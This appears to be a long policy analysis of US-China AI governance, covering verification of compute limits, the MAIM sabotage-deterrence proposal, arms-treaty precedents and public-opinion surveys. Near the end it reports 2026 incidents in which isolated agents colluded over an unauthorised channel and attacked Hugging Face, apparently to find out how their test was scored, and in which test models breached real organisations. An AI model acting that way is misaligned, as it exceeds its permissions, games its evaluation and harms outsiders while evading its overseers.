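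China's own proposals for international governance are mostly about access to AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in July Xi offered to help developing countries develop AI, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These plans would spread Chinese technology around the world. The action plan that Premier Li Qiang announced in 2025 also called for safe and controllable AI and common technical standards, and a Chinese safety association launched that year proposed international cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks". China clearly wants a say in the rules, but it has shown much less interest in a slowdown.

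The American commentator Richard Hanania asks why Beijing isn't already slowing AI research, given how readily it suppresses anything it considers harmful. The Chinese trailer for the video game Grand Theft Auto 6 even had smoking, dancing and cleavage blurred. A government with that much power over its companies could presumably order them to stop training larger models. It may think the danger is small or distant, or that it can control AI as it controls the internet. Or it may fear falling further behind America, in which case it should find a mutual slowdown appealing. China's failure to slow down unilaterally doesn't show which explanation is right, and America hasn't done so either.

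China's reaction to Amodei's call for pacing was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Qi's article for the Global Times quotes several Chinese experts who thought American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a country that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

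Ma thought American companies would keep developing AI while others slowed, much as Senator Rounds thought China would exploit an American pause. Ma turned out to be wrong about at least one company, since Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model in November. Zhou Mi, who works at a research academy attached to China's commerce ministry, said Americans always assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

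The Chinese suspicion is partly justified. Amodei asked for tighter chip controls and wanted democracies to keep their lead, so his plan would have held China back. Its reception shows that China dislikes being asked to stay behind, as any government would, but not how Beijing would respond to equal limits on both countries, or to limits that let China keep more of its compute than it expected. Beijing might still refuse, because equal limits on new development would preserve America's advantage in chips.

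Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States start with the easier step of sharing what it learns about preventing misalignment, even if China gives nothing back. It has a reason to do so because no government wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

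Someone who fears Chinese dominance might object that an AI system that reliably obeys its developers would make a better weapon. The objection has some force, but it succeeds only if dominance is as bad as losing control. If dominance is half as bad (D = 0.5), halving China's 20% risk of losing control would reduce the harm of a Chinese lead from 0.60 to 0.55. The benefit shrinks as D rises and disappears at D = 1.

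### Would China break an agreement?

There is hardly any direct evidence about whether China would keep an AI agreement with the United States, because the two countries have no binding one. The nearest thing is an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed on this in Shenzhen, but neither side put it in a written statement, so it would be hard to prove a violation.

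The power that would help Beijing enforce a slowdown on its companies would also help it keep an AI project secret. Chinese engineers who noticed such a project would find it much harder than American engineers to tell a newspaper or a legislature. That is a good reason to distrust a Chinese promise that nobody can check, whatever Beijing intends when it signs. Someone convinced that China isn't racing now would still need to know whether other countries would notice if it started.

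## Can verification or deterrence replace trust between rivals?

Verification could replace much of the trust that an agreement to slow AI would need, at least for the largest projects. Foreign governments would probably notice if China built a huge new training cluster, but they could easily miss a few hundred chips or a better algorithm. Deterrence needs no agreement, because each country threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. But it relies on much the same information as verification, and acting on a mistake could start a war.

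### What would an agreement have to check?

Inspectors can't directly measure how dangerous a country's AI research is, so an agreement would have to limit things they can check more easily:

1. **Chips:** how many each country has and where they are.
2. **Data centres:** which sites have enough linked chips to train a powerful model.
3. **Training runs:** what the chips are doing and how much computation each run uses.
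4. **Research:** whether anyone has found a way to get the same abilities from less computation.

Barnett and Scher call the equipment, laws and institutions for stopping AI development an "Off Switch". They want governments to build it before deciding whether to use it, a plan that even an opponent of a pause could accept. But they say it is still an open research question how much compute governments would need to monitor during a halt.

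The answer depends on how large a training run the agreement allows. Engineers measure runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic calculations that chips perform. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day and needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Under those assumptions, a 90-day run has the following requirements.

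| Size of the run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A site that needs 450 megawatts uses as much electricity as several hundred thousand American homes, so it is very hard to hide. Half a megawatt would not stand out in a factory's electricity use. An agreement that only stopped training runs larger than today's would therefore be much easier to verify than a strict halt.

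*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out a strict agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, so a single cluster that small is not much of a threat. But inspectors would have to find a great many clusters that are only slightly larger.

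Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a training run that once took 3,200 chips would take 400. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research, as the MIRI draft proposes.

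### How would inspectors check?

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory. Owners would report every sale or move, and inspectors would compare random samples of chips with the records. This could work well for new chips, because few factories can make them.

Existing chips are a bigger problem because outsiders can only estimate how many China has. If ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100s is right and China left 1% off its declaration, those 28,000 chips could complete a training run about 17 times the size of GPT-4's in a year. The Chip Security Act would introduce some tracking of American exports if Congress passed it, but it would not cover chips Huawei makes for Chinese customers.

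Timed messages from trusted servers could also help verify where chips are. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but not closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software. An owner could disconnect a chip to avoid the test, but inspectors would then have a reason to look for it.

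Governments can already search for large data centres with satellites, which can photograph construction and cooling equipment and detect heat. Electricity records would help too. None of this shows what a data centre is doing, because one that answers users' questions can need as much power as one that trains a model. A government could also hide chips inside an industrial site that already uses a lot of electricity.

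Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, check how they are connected and interview the staff. If they visited a random tenth of declared sites each month and always recognised a violation, they would have a 72% chance of catching one continuing violation within a year. But they would never visit a secret site unless the agreement let them demand access to undeclared sites. These inspections need no new technology, though companies would want protection for their model weights and other secrets.

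Network monitoring could help show what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, whereas a small group can answer users' questions mostly on its own. Devices on the cables could limit how much data left each group, which would make it hard to combine the groups for a large run. The method is weaker against reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Much of that work is generating answers, so from outside it can look like ordinary use.

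On-chip mechanisms could check the work in more detail. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed the following procedure:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer gives inspectors a record of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results match.

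If a developer used 1% of its chips for forbidden training, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling would miss chips outside the registry, and an owner with years of physical access might manage to tamper with the mechanism.

Each side would also have to trust whoever designed the chips. Beijing reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200, so it would hardly welcome an American chip that reported on its owner. Separate monitoring devices, which both countries could take apart and examine, might be easier to accept. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND study, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues identify six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use attached monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They think states could eventually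 verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but caution that nobody has yet built or properly tested many of the technologies.

Whistleblowers could report secret sites and forbidden research, which the technical methods are most likely to miss. Governments could offer them rewards and asylum today, but the engineers with the most to report may work for the state that punishes whistleblowers most severely.

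Several imperfect verification methods can work well together. If each of six methods had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, a cheat would escape all six only once in 64 attempts. But a secret data centre full of unregistered chips could escape the registry, routine inspections, network monitors and on-chip checks. The other side would then have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

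Rendall and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence might itself help monitor arms control agreements. It might, but both countries would first have to trust the AI system that did the monitoring.

### Which arms treaty does AI resemble?

The best precedent for intrusive inspection is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. They agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 by 1991.

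Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. They also lived beside one missile factory in each country and could check what left it. At the Soviet factory in Votkinsk, Americans could scan large containers because the factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one.

These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. So the treaty worked well while inspectors were at the factories, but it did not permanently remove the temptation to cheat.

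The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding part of the work behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the West learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

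| Feature of AI | Closer precedent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | INF Treaty | Few factories make them, and inspectors can count them |
| Very large data centres | INF Treaty | Construction and power use are visible |
| Training and ordinary use | Biological Weapons Convention | The same equipment does permitted and forbidden work |
| Algorithms and small training runs | Biological Weapons Convention | A small team can hide them |
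| Model weights | Biological Weapons Convention | One stolen copy can produce many more |

An agreement to slow AI development could adapt the INF Treaty's factory inspections to chips. But that treaty banned every missile of a certain kind, so finding a single one proved a violation. A slowdown would leave millions of chips in legal use, and inspectors would need to know how they were being used.

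The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme largely hidden for more than a decade, but the programme did not give it dominance over its rivals. Aschenbrenner fears that months of secret cheating could be enough to gain dominance in AI. If he is right, inspectors would also have to catch a violation long before it produced a finished model.

The United States has also resisted inspections. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose defence and commercial secrets. American AI laboratories could easily make the same complaint.

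### Could the threat of sabotage work without a treaty?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out and is now Meta's chief AI officer, so he helps lead the kind of project that the proposal might make a target.

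They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. It works like this:

1. Countries spy on one another's most advanced AI projects.
2. A country concludes that a rival is close to a decisive advantage, or is about to lose control of its AI. One warning sign would be AI systems improving themselves with little human help.
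3. It sabotages the project, perhaps by corrupting a training run or disabling a power supply. If covert methods fail, it can attack openly and eventually bomb the data centre.
4. Because every country expects this, none makes an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in something like this position. To make it more stable, they want countries to build data centres away from cities, make their projects easier to observe and explain how they would escalate. The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthen a country's own economy and chip industry. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because it would provoke the sabotage they describe.

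The proposal would appeal to someone who expects China to break every promise, because it only requires China to believe a threat. It also treats loss of control as a danger to both the country that causes it and its rivals.

David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that MAIM did not yet meet the conditions for deterrence. Rivals need to know which actions will bring a response, and to see a violation while they can still stop it. The start of AI self-improvement is a poor threshold because researchers could disagree about when it had begun, and the process might move too quickly for anyone to react. Abecassis wanted clearer thresholds earlier in development. These would leave more time to respond, but a country would have to threaten an attack over AI that wasn't yet obviously dangerous.

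In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and in private. Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly do terrible damage, but sabotage might only delay an AI project, especially if its developers kept copies of the model in several places.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, warns that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could lead to escalation. Mutual assured destruction discourages a first strike, but MAIM requires one before the rival succeeds. A country that expected sabotage might hide or harden its data centres, and bombing them could start a war between nuclear powers.

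Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that countries have often deterred one another without precise thresholds, and can make the thresholds clearer by talking. They thought spies could learn a lot about AI projects because the projects employ many people and have weak security. They also argued that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't permanently destroy a project, since a country can repeat it. In their view, a state that feared for its survival would accept some risk of escalation.

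The reply is convincing about the present. A frontier project needs thousands of chips, many employees and a lot of electricity, so a capable intelligence service probably knows where it is. Barnett and Scher accept that rivals can probably see and sabotage such projects today, but warn that this could change. They also point out that deterrence would require laboratories to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. Better protection against Chinese spies, which nearly everyone in this debate wants, would weaken deterrence.

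The reply is less convincing about mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is running a dangerous project, and that spies would detect a real one 80% of the time but would also report one in 5% of the years when there is none. About 54% of their warnings would then be false. A false warning under a treaty leads to an inspection and some embarrassment, but under MAIM it could lead to an attack on a country that had done nothing wrong.

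Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as medium under mutual threats of sabotage, lower than under a US national project, but they rate the risk of war as equally high in both cases. These ratings fit the argument that deterrence might slow AI down by making each country more willing to attack the other.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The US and Chinese governments have made little progress towards verification. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

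Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they had agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House and State Council statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, differ only slightly. The White House referred to "Super Intelligence" and promised another exchange "by November", while the State Council referred to AI and promised one "in November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use Trump's term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not use it.

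Neither statement limits AI development or lets either country check what the other is doing. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them could reduce accidents without requiring much trust, because each government could try the other's methods for itself.

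The incident channel is a good idea too. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how either government could assure the other that it wasn't attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A warning from the laboratory's government might help, if the other side believed it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

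Trump and Xi reached an unwritten understanding about military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would leave room for smaller autonomous attacks. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

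The Taiwanese report gives 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have published any results from it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. Chan's view gives some support to people who want a lead so that they can negotiate from strength, though the talks have so far produced no limits to verify.

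### How much distrust can each method tolerate?

The expected-loss illustration can show how good verification would have to be. The person in it who is most hostile to China considers Chinese dominance 90% as bad as losing control of AI (D = 0.9). This example assumes that both countries will race unless they sign an agreement to slow down. If China cheats and inspectors catch it early, America starts racing again without losing ground, but if they miss it, America has slowed alone. The table shows the highest probability of cheating that this person could assign to China and still prefer the agreement.

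| Chance of catching a violation early | Highest tolerable chance of cheating, if racing carries a 20% risk of losing control | The same, if racing carries a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 13% |
| 50% | 71% | 23% |
| 80% | 86% | 43% |
| 90% | 93% | 60% |

Someone who expects China to cheat can still want to sign an agreement if verification is good. But people who think AI is fairly safe need much better verification than those who think it is dangerous, because they gain less from slowing down. This may explain why Matheny and others who oppose a pause ask for near-certainty, while some campaigners would accept less. The table omits false alarms and the possibility that good inspections would discourage China from cheating.

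Today's dialogue requires a lot of trust, because each government has to report its own failures honestly and believe the other's reports. Visits to declared data centres would require less. They could work where a government meant to comply but worried that some of its companies might not.

Satellites, a chip registry and the right to inspect suspicious sites could together detect cheating by a government willing to try it, as long as the cheating required tens of thousands of chips. They could not detect cheating that required only a few hundred chips as reliably. On-chip mechanisms might make such small-scale cheating easier to detect once engineers have built and tested them, but only on chips that inspectors know about and whose designers both sides trust.

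Deterrence can work even against a rival that would break any promise. But it requires each government to trust the other not to mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance or answer limited sabotage with war. That may be harder than trusting a rival to let inspectors into a chip factory.

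## Do risk beliefs or trust better explain who wants to slow AI?

Among ordinary people, beliefs about the dangers of AI explain support for slowing it better than trust in government does. How much distrust of China matters is less clear, because none of the studies discussed here measures it alongside support for a slowdown. After a series of AI hacks in 2026, some politicians and executives who already took the risk seriously began to support slowing AI, but those who denied the risk hardly changed their positions.

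### Whom do people trust with AI?

In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April and ran two separate surveys in the United States, according to IT-Online. Respondents could say they had "a lot of" trust, "some", "not too much" or none (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). The table combines "a lot of" and "some", using figures from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) and Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025).

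| Who would regulate AI | Median trust across the 25 countries | Trust among Americans |
|---|---|---|
| People's own country | 55% | 44% |
| European Union | 53% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 13% |

Americans trust the European Union about as much as the U.S. government, so their distrust of China is not a general distrust of foreigners. Their trust in their own government depends heavily on party. With Donald Trump in office, 54% of Republicans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Poushter and colleagues found similar gaps in most countries between supporters of the governing party and everyone else.

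These answers only roughly measure the fears behind the case against pausing, because a government might regulate its chatbot companies well and still use AI to dominate its neighbours. People who are excited about AI also tend to trust everyone more to regulate it. Pew Research Center found this pattern for trust in the United States in 19 countries and for trust in China in 15, which suggests that some of the apparent trust in governments is optimism about AI.

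### Do voters put safety or the race first?

Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many don't feel strongly about it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. The top two answers were much more common among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and among people over 65 (56%) than people under 30 (26%). Results also depend on how the question is asked. A survey that asked people to rate American dominance in AI from 0 to 10 led to RAND's headline *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*.

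Few Americans share their president's confidence that the country is ahead in AI. In a Pew survey, 12% said America was more advanced than China, while 36% said China was more advanced. Even among Republicans, only 17% thought America was ahead. If fear of falling behind determined most voters' views on slowing AI, one would expect them to reject safety rules that might slow their country further.

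Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters had a similar result, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. The campaign wants such guardrails, so it had an interest in the result.

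But stricter rules differ from a slowdown, and voters' views of a halt depend on the other options in the poll. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. One option was to ban systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is essentially a pause.

| Question | Support for the restriction | Support for the alternative |
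|---|---|---|
| Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% | 8% |
| A ban, or no regulation? | 63% | 17% |
| A ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% | 66% |

The share of these voters who want something like a pause is 82% or 21%, depending on what counts as one. The institute also found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. That question combines two claims, so we can't tell how many people agreed mainly with the second.

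In the same poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls to keep AI from America's adversaries. Many voters evidently see no conflict between restraining China and restraining American companies. The conservative Heritage Foundation doesn't see one either. Its *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues for federal safety standards on the grounds that America will lose to China if people don't trust American AI enough to use it.

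### Do messages about a rival change minds?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this early, in a survey published in 2019. They surveyed 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

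- A security official urged America to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning but appealed to humanity's common interest.

Respondents then said whether America should invest more in military AI even if that worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as others to want cooperation with China.

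Only Musk's warning clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The official's appeal to stay ahead had little effect. Fear of China may have limited influence, or the article may have added nothing new, since everyone had already read about an arms race. This all happened before ChatGPT existed, and the danger in the articles was war rather than loss of control.

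More recent research suggests that harsh language about a rival can make cooperation less popular. In September 2026, a reader named Lorenzo Falcucci complained to The Straits Times about Dario Amodei's descriptions of China. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he wrote that a study, which he didn't name, had shown that negative portrayals of adversaries increase public resistance to cooperating against common threats. The study was probably *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025), which closely matches his description but is about Iran.

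In October and November 2018, Ghosn and Bayram told 1,000 Americans about a fictional senator who had opposed working with Iran but now thought that doing so was necessary to defeat the terrorist group ISIS. In one version, he had said only that America should never cooperate with Iran. In the other, he had called its leaders an "apocalyptic cult" and compared an agreement with them to one "with the devil". People then rated their own support for cooperation from 1 to 4.

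When the senator was a Republican, the harsher language lowered average support from 2.85 to 2.45. The estimated chance that someone would strongly support cooperation fell from 20% to 9%. Harsh language from a Democrat lowered support less, leaving that chance at 13%.

The study is better evidence about demonising a rival than about criticising one, because even the milder senator firmly opposed Iran. Amodei's "authoritarian" is also much less harsh than "apocalyptic cult". Still, insults made people less willing to work with Iran against ISIS, a shared enemy in the experiment much as misaligned AI might be for America and China. That fits displacement, in which attention to a rival reduces attention to a common danger.

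Americans of both parties seem open to messages about China. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* analyzes transcripts from CNN and Fox News, both of which increasingly portrayed China as a threat between 2010 and 2020. In the experiment in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States*, warnings about China moved Democrats' and Republicans' foreign-policy views in parallel, whoever delivered them. These studies show that warnings about China can change opinions, but they concern foreign policy in general and don't show that such warnings make people oppose a slowdown in AI.

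A tiny experiment points the other way. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong about relations between America and China over the next 100 years. About half first imagined being a US president whose advisers recommended attacking China after an AI breakthrough there. This group put the chance of a robust mutual pause at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. But participants were asked whether they expected a pause, not whether they wanted one, and 38% of those who read the scenario authorised the attack. With about 20 people in each group, either result could easily change in a larger sample.

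### Has anyone measured risk and trust together?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. It uses a survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause. Respondents said how much they supported campaigns and regulation to slow AI development. They also said how much they trusted governments, AI companies and AI itself, and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or harm them, other Americans or future generations.

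Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI. Among people with similar backgrounds and levels of trust, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from the average.) The figure for trust in government was 0.16, about a third as large. Trust and demographics together explained at most 28% of the variation in support, and adding perceived risk raised that to 46%.

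People who trusted the government more were also more likely to support slowing AI. Bullock and colleagues were mostly measuring trust in the government as a regulator, since two of their three questions were about its power to regulate AI. Their result therefore may not contradict the national-security case, in which trust in the state is a reason to keep going. On the third question, which asked only how far people trusted governments, those with more trust were less likely to support slowing, with a correlation of −0.28 before any adjustment. Whether trust goes with more or less support for slowing AI may depend on what people think the government would do with its power.

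A larger survey also found that risk beliefs mattered more than trust. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Those who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, while trust in government made no significant difference.

Lundgren and Tallberg then showed people pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Whether governments or companies made the rules had about a quarter of that effect, as did whether the rules were national or international. But the policies included nothing about what a rival would do, so nobody had to give up a national lead to choose safety.

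Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. One would expect this if people in the two leading AI powers were warier of restricting their own country, though Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask Americans and Chinese people how much they trusted each other.

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about military uses of AI and their trust in foreign powers. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia tended to support military AI more. Across the whole sample, so did people who believed AI is risky, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their own army needs. If so, people who fear AI do not always want less of it.

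| Study | Beliefs about AI risk | Trust in one's own government | Trust in rivals | What people supported or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | Yes, including extinction | Yes | No | Slowing or banning AI |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Yes, in general terms | Yes | No | Regulating AI |
| Jungherr and colleagues | Yes, in general terms | Only where it is a major power | Yes | Military uses of AI |

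Even a survey with all the right questions could miss substitution if researchers estimate only one average effect of perceived risk for everybody, as Bullock and colleagues did in their main analysis. If trust settles the question for some people, perceived risk should have little effect on them and a normal effect on others. In the expected-loss illustration, the person most hostile to China wants to race whether the risk is 1% or 30%, whereas someone with a milder view switches to slowing down at about 13%. Researchers could look for this pattern by telling randomly chosen groups that the risk was 1%, 10% or 30% and asking whether their country should slow down.

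### Did the hacks of 2026 change anyone's mind?

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scoring them. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A malicious software package made by one of the models,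 Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

No one had told these agents to attack outsiders, so the incidents were a sign of misalignment, although people regained control. The incidents are therefore a rough natural test, in which people whose views depend on the risk should have become more willing to slow down, while people who had decided based on trust should not have changed their views. The table compares public statements from before and after the July attack. A dash means no statement is given.

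| | Before | Later, on AI risk | Later, on China | Later, on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Donald Trump | America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" | "It's a hoax" | "We're leading China in AI" | Opposed |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | — | Humans should take part in military decisions | The two countries can share ways of testing models | — |
| House Speaker Mike Johnson | — | Companies must ensure "that their products are safe" | America must keep its edge | Opposed to a moratorium |
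| David Sacks, former White House AI adviser | With too much regulation, "we could lose this AI race to China" | Unreleased models may be "scary enough" for a company to slow down | — | Companies may, but without new rules |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | Chip controls on China have failed | The dangers are overblown | America must win but should sell to China | Opposed |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Even a substantial slowdown is untenable | A swarm could soon take over much of the internet | Democracies must keep their lead | In favour, within the lead |
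| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | People could lose control, or one person or company could gain too much power | — | In favour |

Most of the later remarks by Trump, Johnson and Sacks come from The Straits Times, and Altman's two dangers come from Kumari. Altman's earlier view is the one in the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which he and Amodei signed in May 2023. According to POLITICO's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026), Sacks was on Fox Business in June 2026 when he made his remark about losing the race. He was arguing against an "FDA for AI", a system that would approve new models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

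Amodei is the clearest case of someone who changed his conclusion while still distrusting China, but he had already taken misalignment seriously. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed him.

Trump's unchanged position doesn't show that distrust of China had settled the question for him, because he dismissed the danger and so never had to say what he would do if it were real. In a clear case of substitution, a person would agree that the hacks had raised the risk of losing control and still want AI development to go just as fast, but none of the opponents in the table said this.

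An earlier decision suggests that the Trump administration will accept some delay in AI when it believes in a risk. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's advanced models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get round their cybersecurity safeguards, The Straits Times reports. It had no AI safety law to use, so it relied on export controls. Officials held back two of America's best models even though China was still developing AI. The ban was much less than a pause, because it was aimed at misuse and did not stop anyone from training new models.

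Sacks kept his conclusion but changed his emphasis. In June he warned that an approval system could give China the lead. In the September posts quoted by The Straits Times, he didn't mention China but accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer companies. He may well believe both arguments, but if either one is enough for him to oppose the rules, new evidence about China alone wouldn't change his mind.

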